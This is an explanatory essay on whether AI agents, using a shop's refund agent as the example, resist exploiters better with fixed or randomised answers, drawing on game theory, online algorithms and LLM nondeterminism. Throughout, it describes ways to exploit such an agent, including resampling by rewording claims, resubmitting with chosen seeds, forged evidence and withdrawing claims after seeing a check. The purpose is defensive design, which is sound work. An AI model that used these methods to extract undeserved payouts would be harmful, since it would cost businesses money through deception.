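# Fixed or randomised answers as a defence for AI agents against exploiters

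## Two ways to exploit an AI agent: predicting its answer and asking again

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on requests, for example by paying out money, granting access or booking a delivery. Exploiters are people or programs that gain at the agent's expense by choosing how, when and how often to deal with it. A designer can defend against them by fixing the agent's answers, so that the same case always gets the same response, or by letting chance pick the answer. An exploiter can learn a fixed answer and plan around it, or keep asking until chance produces an answer he likes. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, have worked on prediction since the 1920s. Their basic model leaves out repeated requests, and this omission causes much of the difficulty in choosing between the two defences.

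### A refund agent and two people who cheat it

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. The agent has to refuse refunds the shop does not owe, but it mistakenly pays 1% of undeserved claims. It also has to choose which claims to check, for instance by asking for a video of the damage, because the staff cannot check them all.

Real retailers have the same problem as the imaginary shop. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*, the head of a bedding company describes a customer who claimed that a set of sheets had arrived torn and sent photographs as proof. One of the photographs had an AI watermark. The company asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back. The article cites an estimate by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent, with losses of more than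 100 billion dollars a year. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, points out that when people hand decisions to software, a fraudster only has to fool the AI they ask for help.

Suppose the shop's agent checks every claim above 100 dollars and no claim below. A customer who has filed a few claims notices the threshold. From then on he files false claims for 95 dollars, which the agent never checks. He can do this just by knowing the rule, without tricking the agent into anything.

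A different customer wants a refund for a parcel that arrived undamaged. The agent refuses, so he opens a new chat and sends the same claim again. If the agent decides afresh each time, every attempt has a 1% chance of success. He needs a hundred attempts on average, which a short script can make for him.

A *situation* is everything about a request that should affect the answer, such as the order, the item, the customer's history and the evidence, however the request is worded. A *pinned answer* is one that the agent chooses once for a situation and repeats whenever that situation recurs. A *fresh draw* is an answer that the agent chooses at random each time somebody asks. *Resampling* means asking again for a fresh draw and acting only on a favourable one. With fresh draws, the 1% error rate gives every undeserved claim a one-in-a-hundred chance of success at each attempt, so a patient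 exploiter can get any of them through. With pinned answers, the same error rate means that about one situation in a hundred has a permanently wrong answer, and the exploiter can't change the answers to the other ninety-nine by asking again.

### Matching pennies

Game theorists call a complete plan of play a strategy. A *pure strategy* fixes every choice in advance, while a *mixed strategy* gives each possible action a probability. A pure strategy is the special case of a mixed strategy in which one action has probability 1. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes mixing in the traditional way, as the player leaving the choice to a random device.

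The smallest game in which this matters is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Let the agent win 1 if the sides match and lose 1 if they differ. Whatever it loses, the opponent wins, which makes the game *zero-sum*. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | +1 |

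An agent that always shows heads loses 1 every round to an opponent who knows this. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) gives the opponent's average winnings when the agent randomises. If the agent shows tails with probability p, the opponent earns an average of 1 − 2p per round by showing tails and 2p − 1 by showing heads. At p = 0.6, he shows heads and wins 0.2 per round on average. At p = 1/2, both averages are zero, so he gains nothing on average from heads, tails or any mixture of them, even if he knows the agent's exact odds.

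This holds only if the tosses are really random. An agent that alternates heads and tails shows each side half the time but loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern. Pavlovic and colleagues give a subtler example, the string made by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one number after another. In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as it would in coin tosses, yet anyone who knows the recipe can predict the next digit. An agent therefore needs the random device in the textbook definition, and language models mix poorly without one.

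The even mix protects the agent from a clever opponent, but it also keeps the agent from exploiting a careless one. If an opponent shows heads every time, the agent could win 1 a round by matching him, but the even mix still earns it zero on average.

### Measuring how far an opponent can go

The *best response* to a strategy is the action that earns most against it. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average payoff when both sides play optimally. Each such game has only one value (*Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, 2022), and for matching pennies it is 0. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than the game's value an opponent can earn by playing a best response to it, a definition close to the one in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021). *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023)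 computes it by subtracting the opponent's equilibrium payoff from their best-response payoff. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, a known pure strategy has exploitability 1, a 60:40 mix has 0.2, and the even mix has 0.

The checking task shows why it helps to keep value and exploitability apart. Say that claims come in two sizes, 300 dollars and 100 dollars, and that the staff have time to check only one size on any day. An exploiter files one false claim. If it escapes the check he collects the money, and if not he gets nothing. (The sums are invented, and they leave out honest customers and any penalty for cheating.)

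| Agent's rule | Exploiter's best response | He earns on average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the 300s | File for 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Always check the 100s | File for 300 | 300 | 225 |
| Toss a fair coin | File for 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Check the 300s with probability 3/4 | Either | 75 | 0 |

The value here is 75 dollars in the exploiter's favour, because with so few checks the shop loses something even when it plays perfectly. The odds of 3/4 are the ones that make him indifferent, since a quarter of 300 equals three quarters of 100. The third row shows that a fair coin does worse than the better of the two fixed rules, by 50 dollars a claim. Advice to randomise is of little use until somebody works out the odds, and an agent that gets them badly wrong would do better to stick to a sensible fixed rule.

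Researchers still grade game-playing programs by their exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes each player's exact best response and averages how much the players could gain by switching to it. The paper's reason for using this measure is that a program can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular flaws, yet still be very vulnerable to an opponent who studies it. The same reasoning applies to refund agents, so a month of trials with ordinary customers measures an agent's error rate but not its exploitability.

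Being predictable also hurts in games far larger than matching pennies. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only the squares that their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents a program that plays the game at a superhuman level. The paper explains that an opponent who knew a player's pure strategy could predict every move, and would in effect be playing ordinary chess against someone who sees only part of the board. In one position, White gains almost a pawn on average by usually bringing out a knight and occasionally the queen. The knight threatens a pawn and the queen threatens the king, and Black cannot answer both threats with one move. The program therefore keeps randomising its moves. In poker, a fixed strategy can come closer to optimal play, because the random deal of hidden cards already conceals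 some information.

### The minimax theorem, and being found out

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that odds like these always exist. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states the result for any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies. The largest average gain that one player can guarantee equals the smallest average loss the other can limit himself to, and each has a mixed strategy that achieves this amount.

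In matching pennies, those two numbers differ when players can use only pure strategies. The agent gets −1 if it must reveal its choice first and +1 if the opponent must. When both can mix, both numbers are 0, and a player can announce the odds in advance without losing anything. The shop could therefore publish the 3/4 rule on its website, and the exploiter would still average 75 dollars.

In their 1944 book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern interpreted randomising as a way to avoid being found out. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Morgenstern thought it needed explaining why a search for rational behaviour should lead to probabilities. The usual explanation is concealment. *Mixed Extensions of decision-form games* (2011) says that opponents cannot discover what a player is going to do, "since he himself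 does not know it." *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) builds on this idea with a model in which each player thinks his opponent may have found out his mixed strategy. It combines this with a later view, due to John Harsanyi, and concludes that an equilibrium mix is partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomising to expect. In this model, the opponent may find out the probabilities a player uses. Finding out the result of the draw is a different problem, because the draw settles on a definite action that an opponent could discover.

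The theorem also covers only averages. The blog post *when min max is wrong* (2009) describes a game where the minimax strategy is fair but exposes the player to swings of a million dollars, while a safer strategy loses a tiny amount on average. Its writer would take the small loss. A shop that handles thousands of modest refunds can rely on the average, but someone guarding one very large payment may reasonably accept a slightly worse average to avoid the risk of a huge loss.

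### When the opponent can throw a draw away

In a variant of matching pennies, the agent still tosses a fair coin and the opponent still chooses his side first, say tails. But the opponent sees the agent's coin before the round counts, and he may cancel the round and have the agent toss again. He pays c for each toss.

If the coin shows heads, the sides differ, so he lets the round stand and collects 1. If it shows tails, he abandons the round. Half of all tosses come up heads, so he needs an average of 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 tosses and earns 1 − 2c per completed round on average. The even mix was supposed to hold him to 0, but he earns more than that whenever c is below 1/2. At c = 0.1 he earns 0.8, and at c = 0 he earns 1, the same as he would against an agent that always showed heads.

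Changing the coin's odds does not protect the agent. A coin that favours heads only shortens the opponent's wait, and if it favours tails, he picks heads at the start. The agent also receives none of the cost the opponent pays. It loses 1 in every completed round whether c is 0.01 or 0.49, so raising c does not help it until c is high enough to keep the opponent away. An opponent who has already paid for a bad toss must choose between accepting a loss of 1 and going on, which is worth 1 − 2c to him. Going on is better as long as c is below 1. A c between 1/2 and 1 will therefore deter a sensible exploiter from starting, but it will not stop one who has already started.

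All of this is consistent with von Neumann's guarantee, because the opponent has acquired a strategy, "toss until heads", that the original game does not contain. The guarantee assumes that the opponent commits before the draw is revealed and that the draw counts. The rules of the game build in both conditions. In the version that Pavlovic and his colleagues analyse, both players show their coins simultaneously and every round pays out. Both conditions matter, because an opponent who may look first but cannot cancel shows the opposite side and wins every round, while one who must commit first but may cancel earns 1 − 2c.

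Refund claims easily break the second half. Suppose the shop checks 300-dollar claims with probability 3/4, as the table recommends, and treats a claim as withdrawn if the customer doesn't respond to a request for a video. An exploiter who receives the request can let the claim lapse and file again. One filing in four escapes the check, so after four filings on average he collects 300 dollars less his costs. The published odds were meant to limit his average gain to 75 dollars. The customer with the torn sheets also went silent when asked for further evidence. The bedding company had asked for a call because it was suspicious, not at random, but in either case a claimant can try again if a lapsed claim has no consequences. The task of refusing undeserved refunds has the same weakness. With a 1% error rate, an exploiter needs a hundred attempts on average, so a 100-dollar refund is worth pursuing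 as long as each attempt costs less than a dollar.

If the agent's answer is fixed rather than decided by a toss, an exploiter can't get a different answer by asking again, but he may be able to predict it. So for each of its two tasks, the shop has to work out whether it would lose less to an exploiter who knows the answer before he asks or to one who can keep asking until he likes the answer.

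## What to establish first: what the exploiter can see, and whether a fixed answer is safe

Whether the shop loses more by being predictable or by letting people ask again depends on what an exploiter can learn before he has to commit, and on whether the decision has a *safe fixed answer*. The shop can find out both before it writes any rules. A safe fixed answer is one that loses nothing even when the exploiter knows it in advance.

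### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

The claim checks show how much the exploiter's knowledge matters. If he knows that the shop checks the 300-dollar claims with probability 3/4 but doesn't know the result of the day's draw, he averages 75 dollars per false claim.

Suppose he also learns the result of the draw. He files for 100 when the staff are checking the 300s and for 300 otherwise. He now averages 3/4 × 100 + 1/4 × 300 = 150 dollars.

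| Shop's rule | He earns if he knows only the odds | He earns if he knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the 300s | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a fair coin | 150 | 200 |
| Check the 300s with probability 3/4 | 75 | 150 |

Once the draw leaks, the shop does best to check the 300s every day, because he gets 300 dollars instead of 100 on any day it checks the 100s. The mix that was best against someone who knew only the odds now costs the shop 50 dollars more per claim than the fixed rule.

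He might predict the draw. Programs often compute their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can compute the same numbers. A better source of randomness would prevent this. But he might also wait to see whether the agent asks for a video and withdraw his claim if it does. Even perfect randomness wouldn't prevent that, so the shop has to change the order of events, for example by treating a claim as final once he files it.

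In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study opponents who can examine an AI agent before dealing with it. This examination, which they call simulation, could mean reading the agent's code or running a copy in a test environment, and it reduces the opponent's payoff by a fixed amount. The opponent learns the agent's probability of taking each action under *mixed-strategy simulation*, and the action it will actually take under *pure-strategy simulation*.

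In their example, a robot plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability 1/3, using an internal random number generator. An opponent with mixed-strategy simulation learns only these probabilities, which don't help him win. An opponent with pure-strategy simulation learns the actual move and wins every game. The robot's owner could instead have three robots, one that plays only rock, one only paper and one only scissors, and send one at random. The overall odds are the same, but either kind of simulation now reveals the exact move, because the random choice is made before the opponent runs the simulation.

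A shop could easily make this mistake if the manager draws a rule each morning and sets the agent to check one size of claim all day. An exploiter can send a small test claim early and know the rule for the rest of the day. If the agent draws separately for each claim, he learns only about the odds from the test, but staff must be able to switch between sizes during the day. Separate draws also give him a reason to withdraw a claim and file it again to get a new draw.

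A designer can find out most of this by following one request through the system. The points to check are whether an outsider can run a copy of the agent, and with the same seed; whether the random draw happens before or after the request arrives; what the reply reveals; and what the sender can still change after reading it. If nobody knows the answers, it is safer to assume that exploiters will learn the odds of each answer, because anyone who deals with the agent often enough can estimate them.

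### When it pays to be predictable

Unlike the exploiter, who wants to take the agent's money, many people who try to predict an agent only want to know whether they can trust it. Secrecy can hurt the agent when it deals with them.

Kovařík and his colleagues show this with a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it 100,000 dollars, from which it will make a profit of 40,000. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

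| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects. She knows this, so she walks out and they both get nothing.

If Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do, sending an honest robot every time still isn't stable, because she would stop paying and Bob would start to cheat. But there is an equilibrium in which both gain. With these payoffs, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time and Alice examines the robot 80% of the time. On average, she earns 17.6 and he earns 20.

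The arrangement collapses if Alice can learn only the odds that the robot will cooperate. Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, then notices that she would still trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, so he sends that instead. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns her 20p − 100(1 − p), which stays above zero until p falls to 100/120, or about 83%. She needs 85% to recover the 2 she paid to examine the robot, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust it, so Bob can go down to 83%. Trusting the robot then earns her nothing, and she loses the 2. She therefore doesn't examine it, Bob has no reason to send anything but a defector, and she walks out again.

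A shop is in Bob's position towards its honest customers. Someone deciding whether to buy a sofa online wants to know that the agent will pay a refund if the sofa arrives broken. If the agent decides afresh each time, she can learn at most how often it pays by testing it, and the shop can later let that rate fall. If everyone knows that the shop pins its answers, a test shows her what the agent will do in that situation. In the model, an opponent who examines a robot that never randomises learns its exact action whichever kind of simulation he uses. By committing to pinned answers, the shop lets customers learn what the agent will do, which is more useful to them than knowing how often it pays. Exploiters can learn this too, so the argument supports pinning the payment of refunds that the shop owes but has little bearing on how it selects claims for checking.

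Alice can still trust the robot to some extent when she learns only its odds of cooperating, provided she has a middle option. Kovařík and colleagues add one in which she earns 10 if the robot cooperates and loses 25 if it defects, and the robot can't tell how far she is trusting it. Bob no longer gains by lowering the odds of cooperation to 83%, because below 75/85, or about 88%, she would switch from full to partial trust and his profits would drop. In the resulting equilibrium, he mostly sends the 88% robot and occasionally one that always defects. With a simulation cost of 2, I calculate average payoffs of about 3.4 for her and 17.2 for him, which is far from the honest outcome but better for both than walking out.

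Trust sometimes depends on keeping a random draw hidden. Kovařík and colleagues describe Bob, who keeps his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict the exact password, she would empty the account, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only that he picks passwords at random, his money is safe and they can do business. An agent may therefore need to treat people predictably while using secrets they can't predict. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that working out whether odds-only simulation helps is NP-hard for games in general, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every game, and a designer has to look at the particular one.

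### Exploiters who learn from earlier answers

A customer who files twenty claims can also learn from the replies. Computer scientists classify such opponents in their work on *online algorithms*, which are programs that must answer each request before they see the next. They usually grade these programs by *competitive ratio*. This compares the program's total cost with the lowest cost anyone could have achieved for the same requests with hindsight. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three adversaries:

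- The *oblivious* adversary writes the whole list of requests in advance. He knows how the program works, but he sees none of its draws.
- The *adaptive online* adversary reads each answer before he makes the next request. He has to serve every request himself as he makes it, and the program's cost counts against his.
- The *adaptive offline* adversary also reads each answer before he makes the next request, but he waits until the end and then serves the whole list in the cheapest possible way.

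A fraudster who uploads a hundred claims in one batch is oblivious, while one who types into a chat window and reads the replies is adaptive. None of the three kinds of exploiter can predict a random draw the program hasn't made yet.

The standard example is a computer with room for K pages of data in its fast memory. When it needs a page that isn't there, it has to fetch that page and discard another. If the program always follows a fixed rule, an adversary can work out which page is missing and request that page every time. No deterministic program can guarantee a ratio of its fetches to the fewest possible that is better than K. Against an oblivious adversary, which can't see the program's random choices, a randomised program can achieve a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For K = 100, that is about 5.2 instead of 100.

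The benefit disappears against stronger adversaries. A program that throws out a page at random has a ratio of K against the adaptive online adversary, and the adaptive offline adversary can push it to K times the sum above, or about 519 for K = 100. Ben-David and colleagues prove more generally that if a randomised program guarantees a certain ratio against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic program guarantees the same ratio.

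The proof treats the requests and answers as a game between a requester and an answerer, which the requester wins if he drives the cost above the promised ratio. Suppose he had a plan that won against every deterministic answerer. A randomised program chooses at random among deterministic programs, so his plan would beat it too. That contradicts the assumption that the randomised program stays within the ratio, so he has no such plan. Whatever he asks first, then, the answerer has a reply that still leaves him without a winning plan, and the same is true of each later request. Giving such a reply every time is a deterministic program that never loses.

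Randomness can help only to a limited extent against the adaptive online adversary. If a randomised program achieves a competitive ratio of c against this adversary, some deterministic program achieves a ratio of c² or better, up to an additive constant.

A shop with adaptive exploiters can still save money by randomising. The theorem measures a rule's loss as a multiple of the smallest loss possible with hindsight, but the shop cares about dollars. Against an exploiter who has watched every earlier check but can't foresee the next, the 3/4 rule loses 75 dollars per false claim, while the best fixed rule loses 100. With hindsight the shop would have checked the right size each time and lost nothing. Neither 75 nor 100 is a finite multiple of zero, so both rules fail by the theorem's measure, even though the 3/4 rule saves the shop 25 dollars per false claim.

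The proof also requires a finite set of possible answers, and it shows only that a good deterministic program exists. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game, due to Deng and Mahajan, in which a computable randomised program matches the hindsight optimum but no computable deterministic program achieves any fixed ratio. For many common problems, they can construct the deterministic program, at a slightly worse ratio. The proof further assumes that the answerer can choose the right reply every time. A refund agent with a 1% error rate can't, and fixing its answers makes it repeat the same mistakes.

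### Testing for a safe fixed answer

If a zero-sum game is small enough to write down, you can quickly check whether a fixed answer is safe. The agent's payoffs go in a table, with its options as rows and the opponent's as columns. A fixed answer is safe if the table has a *saddle point*, an entry that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. *Matrix Games* (Narahari, 2012) gives the example of two rival companies, each choosing which of three products to make, with the first company's payoffs as the entries.

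| | Rival makes A | Rival makes B | Rival makes C | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company makes A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Company makes B | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Company makes C | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Highest in column | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

The largest of the row minimums is 1, and so is the smallest of the column maximums. A table has a saddle point exactly when these two numbers are equal, and here it is in the top left corner. The company can announce that it will make product A and still be sure of at least 1, and its rival can limit it to 1 by also making A. Randomising would gain the company nothing against a competent rival. A table can have several saddle points, but they all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which of the safe answers the company picks.

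Refusing an undeserved refund passes the test. The shop loses nothing by refusing, whether or not the exploiter files a claim, but loses 100 dollars each time it pays him. Reading the refusal policy in advance doesn't help him.

The claim checks fail this test. In the shop's payoffs, checking the 300s risks a payoff of −100 and checking the 100s risks −300, so the largest row minimum is −100. Each column contains a 0, because the shop loses nothing when the staff check the size he filed, so the smallest column maximum is 0. These two values differ, so no fixed pattern is safe.

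The test can mislead if the table leaves out a column. "Refuse refunds that are not owed" is safe if the agent can tell which refunds are owed. But suppose it pays whenever a customer sends a photograph of the damage. The exploiter can then send a forged photograph, which adds a column where the fixed rule loses 100 dollars. An agent that refused every claim would avoid this loss, but it would also refuse honest customers, and the table needs a column for them too. A designer should therefore call a fixed answer safe only if it relies on facts the exploiter can't easily fake.

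### Choices that come in fine gradations

A decision without a saddle point doesn't always require randomising. Suppose the staff could do partial checks, each recovering a proportional share of a false claim. The shop could give every 300-dollar claim three-quarters of a check and every 100-dollar claim one quarter. The exploiter would get 75 dollars from either, and there would be no random draw for him to discover. Real checks rarely work like that, since a video call tends to expose a false claim completely or not at all. But some choices can be adjusted by small amounts, including forecasts, which theorists have studied closely.

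A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure he uses. An opponent who controls the weather and hears the forecast first can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls forecasts leaky when the opponent hears them before choosing the weather. A forecaster can guarantee calibration by randomising if the opponent has to choose without seeing the result. A deterministic method can't guarantee it, because the opponent can run the method himself to learn the forecast.

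Foster and Hart point out that the usual score treats days with a forecast of 30.01% as entirely separate from days with a forecast of 29.99%. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days forecast at 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days forecast at 29.99%. The forecaster does terribly by the usual score, even though it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, which is 30%. Their *smooth calibration* score pools neighbouring forecasts. One method of pooling gives a forecast at distance d a weight of 1 − d/δ, which falls to zero at distance δ and stays there.

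With this score, the forecaster can handle the opponent who always does the reverse by announcing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The opponent responds with dry weather and rain in turn, so half the days are wet and every forecast is close to 50%. This works against one particular opponent, but Foster and Hart prove a much stronger result. For any margin of error and any limit on how sharply the weights may change, some deterministic method stays within the margin in the long run against every opponent, even one who hears each forecast before he acts. The method uses only a fixed number of past days, and its forecasts can come from a finite list.

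A shop could use such a method to estimate what share of its claims are false, and it wouldn't have to hide the estimate. But the protection lasts only as long as a small change in the estimate leads to a small change in what the agent does. If the agent checks claims whenever the estimate is above 50% and pays them otherwise, an exploiter can submit false claims when the estimate is 49.99% and honest ones when it is 50.01%. None of his false claims are checked, even though the forecasts remain smoothly calibrated.

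### Fixed rules that run on private information

An agent can also follow a fixed rule and remain unpredictable if the rule depends on something outsiders don't know. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proved the *purification theorem*, which describes such a case. (Poker programmers use "purification" to mean something else.) He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly and randomly from one occasion to the next, and that only that player sees the variation. Each player can then follow a pure strategy that depends on what he sees, while appearing to everyone else to randomise. As the variations shrink, the apparent odds approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

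In the claim-checking example, suppose the extra cost of checking the 300s varies from day to day, anywhere between −4 and +4 dollars with equal likelihood, depending on who is at work, and the exploiter has a similar private cost for filing the larger claim. At equilibrium, the shop checks the 300s whenever its extra cost is below about 2.04 dollars. The shop does not randomise under this rule, and on almost every day it strictly prefers what it does. An outsider sees it check the 300s on 75.5% of days. If the costs vary only between −1 and +1, the figure is 75.1%, and it approaches the 3/4 of the original game as the range narrows further.

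The private fact doesn't even have to affect anyone's payoff. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013), in *Purification and Independence*, show how a player can randomise by using a deterministic rule to turn irrelevant details in their private information into actions. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that, under fairly weak conditions on who knows what, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a suitable pure one and hardly change anybody's expected payoff, whatever the other players do, which is reassuring for a designer who doesn't know the opponent.

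All of this depends on the information staying private. An exploiter who gets hold of the staff rota knows the shop's costs, and so the day's rule. Like someone who knows the draw, he then averages about 150 dollars again. Repeated dealings also put privacy at risk, because each answer may reveal something about the fact behind it. They also complicate the theory. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* examines a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Some mixed equilibria of that game need players to remember only the previous round. The paper proves that, for almost every kind of private variation, fixed rules with an equally short memory can't reproduce those equilibria.

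### Which defence survives which exploiter

The table below shows the exploiter's average earnings from a false claim for each combination of exploiter access and decision type. It assumes that the agent carries out its rule without errors.

| What the exploiter can do | A safe fixed answer exists (refusing an undeserved refund) | All-or-nothing choice with no safe fixed answer (which claims to check) | Finely graded choice (estimating the share of false claims) |
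|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rule or the odds, but not the draw or any private facts | Pinned answer | Mixed strategy at the right odds (75), or a fixed rule that runs on private information | Fixed method, if actions change gradually with the estimate |
| Work out the draw or the private facts in advance | Pinned answer | Best fixed rule (100) until the shop can hide the draw again | Fixed method, on the same condition |
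| See the draw and then change or withdraw the request | Pinned answer | Best fixed rule (100) until requests become final on filing | Fixed method, on the same condition |

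## Pinning answers, and what predictability costs

Refusing an undeserved refund is a safe fixed answer, so the shop's agent should refuse however often an exploiter asks. For a language model to do this, the designer has to decide which requests count as the same situation, and the agent has to give the same answer whenever that situation comes back.

### Storing answers

The simplest method is a cache, a table of past requests and their answers. If the exact text of a new request is already in the table, the agent returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it works out an answer and saves it. An exploiter who sends the same message a hundred times gets the first answer every time.

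An exploiter who adds a comma to his request gets a newly sampled answer, because the cache has no entry for the new text. With a 1% error rate, he has a 63% chance of at least one payment after a hundred wordings and a 95% chance after three hundred. The cache also stores any mistake he finds, so the wording that worked once will work again.

A semantic cache matches requests by meaning. A separate model turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent finds the closest stored request and reuses its answer if the two lists are close enough. This makes it harder to get a new answer by rewording a claim, but two claims can be close in meaning and deserve different answers. "The lamp arrived broken" and "The lamp arrived unbroken, but I don't like it" share a subject and several words. If the threshold for a match is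 loose, the agent may pay the second claim because it paid the first. If the threshold is strict, the agent treats a lightly reworded claim as new. An exploiter can use the first error by imitating a claim that the shop paid, and the second by rewording one that it refused.

For refunds, the shop can avoid comparing texts. It can store each answer under the order number, the item and the reason for the claim, so that a customer who rewrites his complaint gets the same reply each time. But if a customer whose claim failed for lack of proof later sends a genuine video, the stored refusal is wrong. If any new attachment reopens the case, however, an exploiter will attach something new each time to get another answer. The shop has to decide in advance what can reopen a claim, for instance only damage that a member of staff has seen on a live call.

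### Why temperature zero doesn't repeat itself

A designer might instead try to make the model itself repeatable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

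In practice, a model set to temperature zero often still gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

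The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine rounds every result to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. A tiny change in a total can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and everything after that token may then differ too.

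Thinking Machines Lab tested a common explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next, which is that a graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order. The company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip, and every result matched exactly, so it ruled this explanation out.

The real cause is that servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts at the end. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

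So even at temperature zero, a close decision can still vary randomly from one run to the next. If the agent's choice between refusing and paying were as close as the choice between "Queens" and "New York City", it would pay an exploiter about 8 times in 1,000, nearly as often as with the 1% error rate. The count of 80 answers probably overstates the problem for a shop, because two texts can differ in phrasing and still reach the same decision, and rounding won't change a decision that isn't close.

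Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that involve these sums, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that building the fix into SGLang, a program for running language models, slowed it by 34% on average. Fifty trials of a test produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and always one in the new mode. LMSYS recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. It didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, or guarantee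 identical results for a model spread over more than two chips.

Even with the fix, a different chip or software version can change the output. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually controls neither, so it would do better to store its decisions than to rely on the model to reproduce them.

### Fixed seeds

A fixed seed makes a random draw repeatable. LMSYS lets users send a seed with each request. The software computes random-looking numbers from the seed, adds them to the model's scores for the possible next tokens and picks the token with the highest total. Repeating a request with the same seed gives the same text, even above temperature zero.

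This works like an exact-text cache but needs no storage. Rewording defeats it too, because when the exploiter changes a word, the model's scores change, and the same seed can lead to a different decision. A model update can also change every answer at once, whereas stored answers would stay the same.

The shop's software should set the seed, perhaps by computing it from the order and a secret key. An exploiter who can choose the seed can resubmit a claim with different seeds until the agent pays, which is another form of resampling.

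### Majority votes

Caches and seeds make an agent repeat its answers but don't make them any better. A majority vote can do that. The shop runs the model 11 times on the same claim and follows the decision that comes up most often. If each draw is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when at least six draws are wrong. The probability of exactly k wrong draws is

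C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of 11. At p = 0.3, this comes to 0.057 for six wrong draws, 0.017 for seven and 0.004 for eight or more, which makes about 0.08 in total.

| Chance that one draw is wrong | Chance that the majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
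| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 |

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. It makes the model almost always right on a claim that it usually gets right, but raises the error rate from 70% to 92% on a claim that it usually gets wrong.

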